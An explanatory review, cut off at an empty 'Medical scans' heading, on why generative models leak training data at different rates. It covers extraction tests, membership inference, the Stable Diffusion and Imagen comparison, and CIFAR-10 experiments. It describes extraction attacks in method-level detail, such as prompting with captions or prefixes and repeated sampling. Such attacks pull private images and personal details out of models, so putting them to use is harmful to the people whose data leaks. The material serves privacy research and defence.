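# Why privacy leakage differs so much between generative models trained in similar ways

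## What leakage means and how it is measured

Generative models are programs that produce images, text or other material resembling their training examples. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of that output is new, but occasionally an image model reproduces a training photograph almost exactly, or a language model completes a line from an old email with the sender's real phone number. Researchers call this leakage of training data. It raises privacy concerns because developers gather much of the data from the web, including material nobody meant to publish. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out that LAION, the web-scraped dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains medical images of several patients.

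Models that seem similar can leak very different amounts of training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted two families of language models, GPT-Neo and OPT, with passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. GPT-Neo's training data was the Pile, and OPT's overlapped with it. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the passages than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million.

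### How the models produce images and text

A diffusion model is at bottom a noise remover. In training, software takes a clean picture x, picks a noise level t, and mixes the picture with random noise ε:

x′ = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t falls from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The model receives x′ and t and predicts ε, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Different random starts normally produce different images, so if many produce the same one, the model has probably memorized it.

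Most systems also take conditioning, an input that steers the result, such as the class label "dog", a caption or, in some face generators, a numerical encoding of a face. A number called the guidance scale sets how strongly the model follows the conditioning. Usually, the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the conditioning and once without it, and the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions.

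A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt has exactly one continuation. Products more often draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, and researchers commonly set k to 40.

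### Four kinds of leakage that can come apart

A model has memorized a training example when its weights hold that example closely enough for someone to reproduce or reconstruct it. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized example. Extraction is evidence of memorization, but much memorized material is rarely extracted. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that 100,000 attempts per passage would extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

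Membership inference is the narrower task of determining whether an example was in the training data. Models tend to predict their training examples a little better than comparable new ones, and an attacker can look for the difference. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models on random halves of a text collection. For any text, they could then compare the error of models that had trained on it with the error of models that had not. They applied this method to a small model with 140 million weights. Of the 1,000 texts the method ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. Yet none of the 713 could be extracted with any meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

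Identity leakage occurs when generated faces or records resemble a real person in the training data more closely than chance would explain, even if no file is copied. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama", it produced a recognisable picture of him that matched no training photograph. They did not count it as memorized, though they noted that such pictures could still harm someone's privacy. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* that a face can leak from the photographs used to train the generator or from the real faces used for its conditioning.

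A company can change what the public sees by placing an output filter, which blocks or alters some finished outputs, between the model and its users. The filter doesn't change what the model's weights hold. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the filter.

### The test for images

A copied photograph is rarely identical to its original bit for bit, so researchers measure a distance. Nasr and colleagues compared two images value by value:

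distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the pixel values of the two images, and d is the number of values in each image. The distance ranges from 0, for identical images, to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on average. For Stable Diffusion, the team counted a training image as extracted if an output was within 0.15 of it. The four training images nearest to the generated image of Obama were all more than 0.3 away.

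A fixed threshold misfires on plain pictures. On models trained with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the team tried a much stricter cut-off of 0.05, and nearly everything that passed was a blue sky or a green landscape. Any two clear skies consist of much the same pixels. One generated sky lay 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it lay about as close to many others. A genuine copy was slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. The team therefore switched to a relative score:

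score = distance to the training image / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest training images)

A low score means that one training image is abnormally close. Skies no longer pass, because their neighbours are all close.

The opposite error, missing a real copy, also happens. Some outputs are template copies, which reproduce a training image except in one region that varies across near-duplicates (items that differ only in small ways, such as a crop or a recolouring). A common tool for spotting copies is SSCD, a neural network that converts each image into a list of numbers so that images can be compared. Researchers often treat a similarity of 0.7 as an exact copy and 0.5 as a template copy. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, checked these scores against 1,500 generated images that they had labelled by hand. SSCD separated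 exact copies from uncopied images almost perfectly, but it could miss a copy that looked nearly identical overall and differed in one small area. They also found that the same caption can yield a copy on one run and a new image on the next, so any verdict on a caption depends on how many images one generates.

### The test for text

The usual test for text splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix. The model receives the prefix and should produce the suffix if it has memorized the passage. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the prompt "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable. The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each, which was about 25 words in the data Carlini and colleagues used, longer than a typical sentence.

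The older version of the test uses greedy decoding and gives a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced it with a probability. Call the tokens of the passage z₁ to z₁₀₀. The chance that random sampling produces the exact suffix is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given everything before it:

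p = P(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

One pass through the model gives all fifty factors, so there is no need to sample thousands of continuations. Their product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it gives each a 50% chance, which would still be good guessing, p is less than one in a thousand trillion. A suffix can therefore have a probability near 1% only if the model gives nearly every token a very high probability.

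*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted when p reaches 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token. The extraction rate is the number of passages extracted divided by the number tried.

### Why two published rates may not be comparable

That rate depends on which examples researchers try, how long a prefix they supply, how many attempts they allow, and whether they count predictable text as memorized.

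The choice of test examples can affect measured leakage more than any other factor. Carlini and colleagues tested one model of 6 billion weights on two samples from the Pile. They weighted one sample so that heavily repeated passages were as common in it as rarely repeated ones, and the model completed 65% of it when given 450-token prefixes. They drew the other at random, and the model completed about 7% of it, even with 950-token prefixes. Image studies have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues tried the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images for Stable Diffusion but only the top 1,000 for Imagen, a Google model, so the two success rates can't be compared directly. Averages over random passages can also hide the memorization of individual works. Cooper and colleagues found that a model that had memorized, on average, well under 1% of a book collection had memorized nearly all of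 *1984*.

Longer prefixes generally extract more. In the weighted sample, the same model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. There are exceptions that an attacker can use. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) found passages that could be extracted with a short prompt but not with a long one. Combining several minor variations of a prompt increased the amount extracted by more than 20%, and combining versions of a model saved at different points in training increased it by up to 50%.

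If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so it can miss text that is easy to extract by sampling. In one case that Hayes and colleagues describe, the greedy continuation matched the training text for 36 tokens, took a wrong token where the right one ranked second, and did not return to the training text. Random sampling produced the whole suffix about one time in six. On 10,000 passages of email from the Enron corpus, the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B was 1.3% with greedy decoding and 9.04% with unlimited attempts. The choice of decoding method can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling, however many attempts the test allowed.

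A capable model can complete predictable text, such as number sequences, stock phrases and repeated tokens, without having seen it in training, so a correct completion does not always show memorization. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages from the Pile to a GPT-Neo model, which was trained on the Pile, and to a GPT-2 model of similar size, which was trained on a different collection. GPT-Neo completed 40% of them correctly and GPT-2 about 6%. Most of GPT-Neo's 40% is therefore memorization, though the researchers could not have determined how much without the GPT-2 figure.

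### A baseline of text the model never saw

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* requires this sort of check. A model cannot have memorized text that was absent from its training data, so its success on such text measures only how predictable the text is. Only success beyond that level counts as evidence of memorization. For example, when Cooper and colleagues told a chat model to repeat passages word for word, it exactly reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen, so the first figure is not evidence of memorization.

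The main test used OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training set. It gave the model 50-token prefixes from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it, and checked the model's greedy continuations.

| Length of suffix | Training passages completed | Unseen passages completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

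With short suffixes, the model would produce about a quarter of the apparent leakage even on text it cannot have memorized. With 50-token suffixes, this problem nearly disappears. Even the remaining 0.04% is too high, because it comes from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

When the score is a probability, the unseen passages can also set the threshold. If a researcher scores N unseen passages and k of them score at least as high as the passage being tested, that passage's p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). A researcher who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.1% or less will, on average, wrongly flag at most one unseen passage in a thousand. Under that rule, and after subtracting the expected false alarms, 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token suffixes count as memorized, although the raw rate was higher for the 10-token suffixes.

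Other controls suggest that the 0.1% threshold for 50-token suffixes is cautious. The 2025 study of books tested a novel published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff and found no suffix with a probability as high as one in a thousand trillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Studies of generated faces also need baselines, because fixed face-matching thresholds produce false matches even with photographs that the generator never used.

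Suitable controls for this method can be hard to find because recent books may quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the 2025 novel that served as the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove those lines. Sherlock Holmes can have no proper control because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there will be no new stories by him. The test limits false positives, but the number of missed cases is unknown, since a passage that fails the test may still be stored in the weights and extractable with a different prompt.

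### What "trained in similar ways" can mean

Two models can be similar in their data, architecture (the design of the network), developer or size, and a pair that matches in one respect often differs in others. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B have the same developer, were both trained on the Pile and are close in size, but differ in architectural details. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B are close in size but were trained on different text. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B both come from Meta, which trained the later model on far more text. One can attribute a difference in leakage to a single factor with much confidence only when nothing else differs between the two models.

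Leakage may differ between models because of their training data, including what material the developer chose, how many duplicates and near-duplicates it contained, and whether the developer removed them before training (deduplication). Model size, length of training and training method may also matter. One training method provides differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any single example can change the trained model. Another possible factor is conditioning, which happens during training through the captions or labels that accompany the images, and during use through the input that a user gives the finished model. The guidance scale and output filters apply only during use. For language models, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds the way software cuts text into tokens, and lists the effect of training settings such as the learning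 rate among the open questions.

The gap between OPT and GPT-Neo shows how hard it can be to choose among these. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data, dropped parts of the Pile and added new sources. Carlini and colleagues suggested that either careful curation and training had reduced memorization, or a modest shift in the data had changed which passages the models memorized. Without OPT's training data, they could not tell which was right.

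## Stable Diffusion and Imagen

In January 2023, Nasr and colleagues ran the same attack on two text-to-image diffusion models, and their comparison first raised the question of why leakage differs so much between similarly trained models. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model, and Imagen, which Google described in a 2022 paper but did not release. Both products are now outdated, but researchers in this field still usually test Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and No (2026) used it for that reason in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, and noted that researchers had yet to examine newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, systematically.

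### The attack

In this attack, the attacker knows captions from the training data and can request pictures, but cannot see the training images. The team began with repeated images, because models are far more likely to memorize those. To find them, it converted each image into 512 numbers with CLIP, a neural network that gives similar numbers to images and texts with similar content, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their numbers nearly matched. Comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation. The team then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total.

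The team then looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture. It cut each picture into 16 square tiles and defined the distance between two pictures as the distance between their worst-matching tiles. This stopped two different portraits from counting as a match just because they shared a grey background. The team flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures all matched one another. It compared the pictures with the training images only afterwards, to check whether the flags were right.

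This procedure misses some copies, so the counts are minimums. A caption that reproduces its training image on 1% of attempts yields about five copies in 500, too few for the procedure to flag.

### What came out

For Stable Diffusion, 94 training images met the distance threshold of 0.15. The team also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and found 13 more near-copies, for a total of 107. The preprint gives the total as 109, which the conference version corrects. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the model produced her portrait from Wikipedia at a distance of 0.031, not much more than saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG would cause.

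Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the team searched only duplicated images, so it could not tell how much repetition memorization requires. Repetition alone does not guarantee memorization. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a similar number of exact copies with an attack that needed much less computation. The images it extracted had repeated captions more often than other heavily duplicated images did.

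The computation required limited the Imagen test to the 1,000 most duplicated images, and the attack extracted 23 of them. The team published none of the extracted images because some of Imagen's training data was private. Outsiders would need access to the model to repeat the test.

Nasr and colleagues then looked for memorized images that had no duplicates. They scored each training image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP embedding space, and attacked the highest-scoring images, which were the most unusual in each dataset.

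| Images attacked | Model | Tried | Extracted | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most duplicated | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 | 107 | 0.03% |
| Most duplicated | Imagen | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |
| Most unusual | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Most unusual | Imagen | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

### How large the gap is

Imagen's rate on duplicated images is about 75 times Stable Diffusion's, but that ratio means little because the Stable Diffusion test covered 350 times as many images, including ones with fewer copies. If 23 of Stable Diffusion's 107 extracted images were among its own 1,000 most duplicated images, the two models would have the same rate on that group. If all 107 were, Stable Diffusion's rate would be 10.7%, more than four times Imagen's. The totals are compatible with either case.

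Even comparing the 1,000 most duplicated images from each dataset would be flawed, because the thousandth most duplicated image might have many more copies in one dataset than in the other.

The test on unusual images is fairer because it largely removes duplication as a factor and the team ranked the images in both datasets by the same rule. Stable Diffusion also had 20 times as many chances to reveal something, which favours the opposite result.

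Stable Diffusion's zero hits in 10,000 tries are compatible with a small extraction rate, but they limit how high that rate is likely to be. If a fraction p of such images were extractable, the chance of finding none in n tries would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tries, the upper limit is 0.03%. Imagen's three hits in 500 tries give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.7% for its extraction rate, so even the low end is several times Stable Diffusion's upper limit.

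This calculation treats Stable Diffusion's 10,000 images as equally good candidates, but they may not be, because the 10,000th most unusual image is less unusual than the 500th. Among the top 500 for each model, Imagen has three hits and Stable Diffusion has none. If the two models leaked equally, all three hits would be Imagen's about one time in eight. The evidence that Imagen leaked more is therefore reasonable, but it rests on very few images.

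The ceiling also applies only to unusual images and to this attack. Nasr and colleagues chose these images because they expected them to be the most exposed. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. If that holds for large models trained on web data, typical images that occur only once could be easier to extract than the ones Nasr and colleagues tried, and the result of zero in 10,000 would be weak evidence about them.

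### Testing the explanation

Nasr and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to Imagen's larger network. They added that Imagen had trained for more steps and on a smaller dataset. All three causes are plausible, but the published specifications support only two.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 890 million | 2 billion, plus 1 billion in two enlarging models |
| Training steps | About 1.17 million | 2.5 million |
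| Training images | 160 million or 2.3 billion, depending on the source | About 860 million |
| Text encoder | CLIP | T5-XXL |
| What the main model denoises | A compressed version of the image | A 64 × 64 pixel image |

Imagen was more than twice as large as Stable Diffusion, and controlled experiments support the idea that larger models memorize sooner. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained face generators with 1, 4 and 16 million weights on small greyscale photographs. The number of training steps before copies began to appear was inversely proportional to the network's width, a measure of how many features each layer computes. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) reports that larger models also memorized sooner on CIFAR-10, in tests of models with 3 to 201 million weights.

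**Training steps.** Imagen was indeed trained for more steps than Stable Diffusion. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) lists the four stages of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training, which add up to 1.17 million steps. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Imagen, gives 2.5 million. Saharia, Chan and colleagues wrote that they did not find overfitting to be an issue and that further training might improve the model, so they had seen no sign in their usual checks of the copies that the attack later extracted.

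How often a model is trained on each picture depends on the batch size and the size of the training set as well as the number of steps. Imagen processed 2,048 images per step, or about 5.1 billion in total, which is about six passes through its 860 million training images. If Stable Diffusion used batches of the same size, its last 740,000 steps covered 1.5 billion images. If those came from a set of 160 million, the model would have been trained on each picture more than nine times in those steps alone.

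Dataset size is a problem for this explanation. Saharia and colleagues report training Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION. Nasr and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images. By these figures, Imagen's dataset was more than five times as large. Nasr and colleagues also give Imagen as an example of the non-public models with "larger models and datasets".

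*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a different size for Stable Diffusion's dataset, 2.3 billion images, which would make Imagen's the smaller one. That figure describes the English-language part of LAION. The developers sampled from the whole set only for the first 237,000 steps, which at 2,048 images per step would have covered about a fifth of it. They then moved to narrower selections. According to *EVALALIGN* (2024), the last two stages used only images above a minimum size that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive and unlikely to carry a watermark. The 160 million figure probably refers to a selection of this kind. Neither number is a good measure of how much data the model learned from.

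The choice matters a great deal. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the onset of memorization is proportional to the number of training images n and inversely proportional to the width W:

steps before memorization ∝ n / W

One can use this rule to estimate how far Imagen had trained towards that point, relative to Stable Diffusion. In the networks studied, the number of weights grew with the square of the width, so Imagen's 2.25 times as many weights would correspond to 1.5 times the width. Imagen also trained for 2.1 times as many steps. The prediction depends on which count of Stable Diffusion's images one uses. By one count, Imagen's dataset was 5.4 times as large, so it had gone only about 0.6 times as far as Stable Diffusion and should have memorized less. By the other, its dataset was 0.37 times the size, so it had gone more than eight times as far and should have memorized more.

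The rule is a rough guide at this scale because it comes from tiny networks and describes when copying becomes noticeable across a whole dataset. With hundreds of millions of images, reaching that point would take far more training than either model received, as Marion and Wu argue for large diffusion models generally. The extracted pictures are exceptions that the models memorized much earlier, through repetition or for some other reason, and a rule about the average image can't explain why Imagen had more of them.

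### Other differences between the two models

The explanation leaves out several features that could also have affected the results, including the text encoder, which turns a caption into numbers for the image model. Imagen used T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion weights, trained only on text. Stable Diffusion used the text half of CLIP, which Kim and No found contributes to memorization in an unexpected way.

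Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads each caption as 77 positions and fills the unused ones by repeating the end-of-text marker. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole caption in that marker, so a short caption gives the image model dozens of near-identical summaries. When Kim and No blanked out the embeddings of the caption's own words, the model still produced pictures fairly similar to the memorized ones, with an average SSCD similarity of 0.42. When they kept those embeddings and blanked out the end marker and its repeats, the similarity fell to 0.04. This repetition would tend to increase Stable Diffusion's leakage, so it cannot explain why Imagen leaked more, and it may have narrowed the gap between them.

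The models also handle images differently. Imagen generates a 64 × 64 pixel picture, and two further models enlarge it to 1,024 × 1,024. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and then expands the result. The controlled experiments above don't show whether this difference makes copying more or less likely, because Marion and Wu deliberately kept the type of network fixed.

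A third model, DeepFloyd IF, is an open-weight generator that works on pixels in three stages, and *BOOT* (2023) describes it as similar to Imagen. Its developers trained it on 1.2 billion image-text pairs, which they had deduplicated. Webster tried 500 captions on it and got two exact copies and 15 template copies. So a design like Imagen's does not always lead to many exact copies. But Webster had selected those captions for their behaviour on Stable Diffusion, so the test would have missed images that only DeepFloyd IF had memorized.

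Differences in the training data may matter more than any of these factors. Over half of Imagen's training pairs came from internal Google collections, so outsiders can't count the duplicates in them or judge how unusual the images described as unusual were. An image that stands out in one model's training data might be ordinary in the other's.

The 2023 comparison is good evidence that a large image model can memorize a picture that appears only once in its training data, and moderate evidence that Imagen did so more often than Stable Diffusion. It doesn't show why, because the two models differed in size, training length, data, text encoder and image format. Separating these factors would require large models that differ in only one of them, and Dubiński and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at $600,000. Nasr and colleagues ran their own controlled experiments on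 much smaller models trained on CIFAR-10.

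## Seven image generators trained on the same 50,000 pictures

Stable Diffusion and Imagen had different training data, so comparing them could not show how much the models themselves matter. Nasr and colleagues removed that difference by testing seven generators that other researchers had already trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They had each generator produce about a million pictures and counted how many distinct training photographs it reproduced. Two were diffusion models and five were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that learns differently.

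### How GANs and diffusion models learn

A GAN consists of two competing networks. The generator turns random noise into a picture in a single step. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated pictures and learns to tell them apart. Training adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator is more likely to classify its pictures as real. The generator learns about the training photographs only through the discriminator's feedback and never receives them directly.

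A diffusion model does receive the photograph, with noise added, and training rewards it for recovering the original. For a fixed set of training images x₁ to xₙ, one can write down the best possible answer. If y is the noisy picture and σ is the noise level, it is

best guess = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

This is a weighted average of the training images, with those closest to y counting most. When there is a lot of noise, the average is a blur of many images, but as the noise decreases, a single image gets nearly all the weight and becomes the best guess. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would therefore produce only copies of training images.

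### Copies per million pictures

The table also gives each model's FID (Fréchet inception distance), a standard measure of image quality. It compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

| Model | Type | FID | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
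| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

All seven generators used the same training data, so neither duplicates nor the choice of pictures can explain this sixfold range. The highest count is only 0.6% of the training set.

Image quality doesn't explain the gap between diffusion models and GANs either. OpenAI's diffusion model and StyleGAN-ADA have the same FID, but the diffusion model returned twice as many training images. The other diffusion model has a slightly worse FID than StyleGAN-ADA but returned 82 more training images. Nasr and colleagues also concluded that better generators tend to memorize more. This is less clear among the five GANs, because DiffBigGAN had the second-best quality but returned the second-fewest training images.

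The matched pair is not a clean test of the training method, because different teams built the two models with different network designs and training schedules, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Nasr and colleagues trained 256 copies of each of three GAN designs on random halves of CIFAR-10 and tested them with membership inference. When set to wrongly flag one non-member in a thousand, the attack identified about half of the diffusion models' training images and less than 30% of the GANs'. The GANs leaked less even though the attacker had access to their discriminators, which developers can withhold when they share a generator.

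### Leakage during a single training run

Nasr and colleagues also tested their diffusion models at successive points in training. As image quality improved, the share of training images that membership inference could identify rose from 7% to nearly 100%, with 1% of images outside the training set wrongly flagged.

This could mean that good pictures require memorization, but the experiment can't establish that, because the later versions of a model had also trained for longer. The attack identified 5% of members after the model had processed 5 million images (counting repeats) and 99% after 102 million. OpenAI's model processed 64 million, or 1,280 passes through CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate was already above 95% at that length. For networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, under 20% of members are identified at the same false-alarm rate. Nasr and colleagues suggest that this is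 partly because these classifiers have much shorter training runs.

Nearly every training image was thus detectable, although only a small fraction were reproduced. An attacker who has part of a picture can do better than these copy counts suggest. The researchers covered the left half of 100 images, had the model fill each gap 5,000 times, and kept the ten most promising results. These were much closer to the original if the image had been in the training data.

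### Pictures that both kinds of model memorize

Nasr and colleagues extracted 1,280 distinct images from diffusion models they had trained themselves, and 361 from a StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10. If memorization were random, the two sets would share about 9 images on average (361 × 1,280 / 50,000), which the researchers round to 10. They actually shared 244, about two thirds of the StyleGAN's total.

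Some pictures are therefore much easier to memorize than others, even for a generator that never receives them directly. Part of the overlap may have simpler causes. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, and both kinds of model would train on those more often. The relative score used to detect copies may also flag the same pictures for both kinds of model, because a looser copy can be enough when a picture has few similar neighbours.

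Theory also gives a reason to expect such differences in diffusion models. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights of a two-layer denoising network can store individual examples where the training data are sparse, and capture shared statistics where the data are plentiful. When the researchers trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 photographs, the weights held general features instead. Real datasets have both sparse and dense regions, so the same model can memorize some images and generalize from others.

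The membership tests on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The easiest images to identify all looked unusual for the dataset. The hardest were all duplicates, but this is partly an artefact, because a copy could be in the training half when the tested image was not. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* found the opposite pattern.

### Removing the duplicates

To find out how much of the copying was due to duplicates, Nasr and colleagues used an image-matching tool to remove 5,275 images from CIFAR-10, retrained, and again generated about a million pictures. The number of extracted images fell from 1,280 to 986 (23%). The original count had already treated duplicates as one image, so the drop isn't simply due to having fewer images to copy.

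The two counts may not come from the same number of models. The 1,280 images came from 16 models, each of which was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 and generated 65,536 pictures. For the 986, the paper refers to "a diffusion model" in the singular, but also says that the team repeated the earlier generation procedure. If there was only one model, the benefit of deduplication could be smaller than 23%, because sixteen models trained on different halves should expose more distinct images than one, and each had fewer training images, which also encourages copying.

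Both counts seem more likely to be pooled. OpenAI's model, which used the same code as the 16, returned only 301 images after training on the full set with duplicates, so it would be strange for a single model to return 986 after the duplicates were removed. Either way, the retraining experiment was run only once, so the 23% is a rough figure.

Most of the copying remained after deduplication, possibly because the models trained for so long. A CIFAR-10 model processes every picture more than a thousand times, whereas Imagen made about six passes through its data. An extra copy of a picture probably matters less when the model trains on it so often. The researchers expected deduplication to help much more with large web datasets. They also tried to train the CIFAR-10 models with differential privacy, but training failed.

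### Training time and the size of the dataset

The training objective rewards copying, yet diffusion models copy little. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute this to the order in which networks learn. A model that copies must turn each noisy picture into the nearest training image, so its output has to change abruptly at the boundary between one image and the next. Neural networks learn smooth functions first, so a diffusion model learns the general pattern of the data early in training and these abrupt changes much later.

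The team measured both stages using a network with 4 million weights and between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces. It counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. The onset of copying depended on the number of photographs n:

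steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × n

With 1,000 photographs, copying begins at about 300,000 steps, which leaves about 200,000 steps when the model produces good pictures without copies. With 2,000 photographs, copying begins at about 600,000 steps, and this safe period grows to 500,000. A developer who stops at 400,000 steps would get copies from the smaller dataset but not from the larger one, though image quality would be similar. Below about 330 photographs, there is no safe period because copying begins before the pictures are good.

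Training on more data protects individual images even when the number of passes stays the same. In a given number of steps, each photograph in a small dataset usually comes up more often, which could explain why models trained on less data start copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues removed this difference by using the entire dataset at every step, so that after any number of steps, all models had processed each of their photographs equally often. Doubling the dataset still doubled the time before copying began.

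A wider network began copying sooner, but it also reached good image quality sooner, by the same factor. This suggests that a larger model leaks more if its developer trains it for as many steps as a small one, but might leak no more if training stops once quality levels off. However, the team tested only small networks, and the figure of 300 steps is specific to its set-up. With Adam, the optimizer that most developers use, the same two stages appeared on synthetic data after far fewer steps.

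Developers may also get a warning, because in these experiments the model's error on unseen photographs began to rise some time before the first copies appeared.

### Model capacity and the size of the dataset

With enough data, a network of a given size cannot memorize its training set however long it trains. Buchanan and colleagues studied this limit in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their training data were N points scattered randomly around a small number of centres. The model could place M centres, and M served as its capacity. If M equals the number of true centres, the model can describe the true pattern, and if M equals N, it can store every training point.

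Between these extremes, a model can store M of the N points and ignore the rest. This adds training error roughly proportional to the ignored fraction, 1 − M/N, so the added error shrinks as capacity grows. The error from describing the true pattern doesn't depend on M. Above some capacity, storing points gives the lower error, and the researchers proposed that trained models switch to memorization there.

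Their experiments supported this. As M grew, the model's output changed quickly from mostly new points to mostly copies, reaching half copies when M was about four fifths of N. With 1,000 training points, the change comes at about 800 centres, and with 2,000 points, at about 1,600. A model with 1,000 centres would therefore mostly copy the smaller dataset and mostly generalize from the larger one. The team had to fit part of its formula to some of the training runs, but the formula then predicted the others to within one or two centres.

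A centre differs from a weight in a neural network, so developers can't use the four-fifths rule to decide how large an image model should be. The data also contained no duplicates. The researchers found a similarly abrupt change with synthetic pictures made by colouring simple clothing images, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to scattered points.

Real photographs show the same trend. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes a diffusion model that hides parts of an image instead of adding noise. The researchers trained it on portions of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, for 200,000 steps each, and the share of copies in its output rose as the portions shrank. After training on a small enough portion, the model could rebuild a training picture from 5% of that picture.

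### Medical scans

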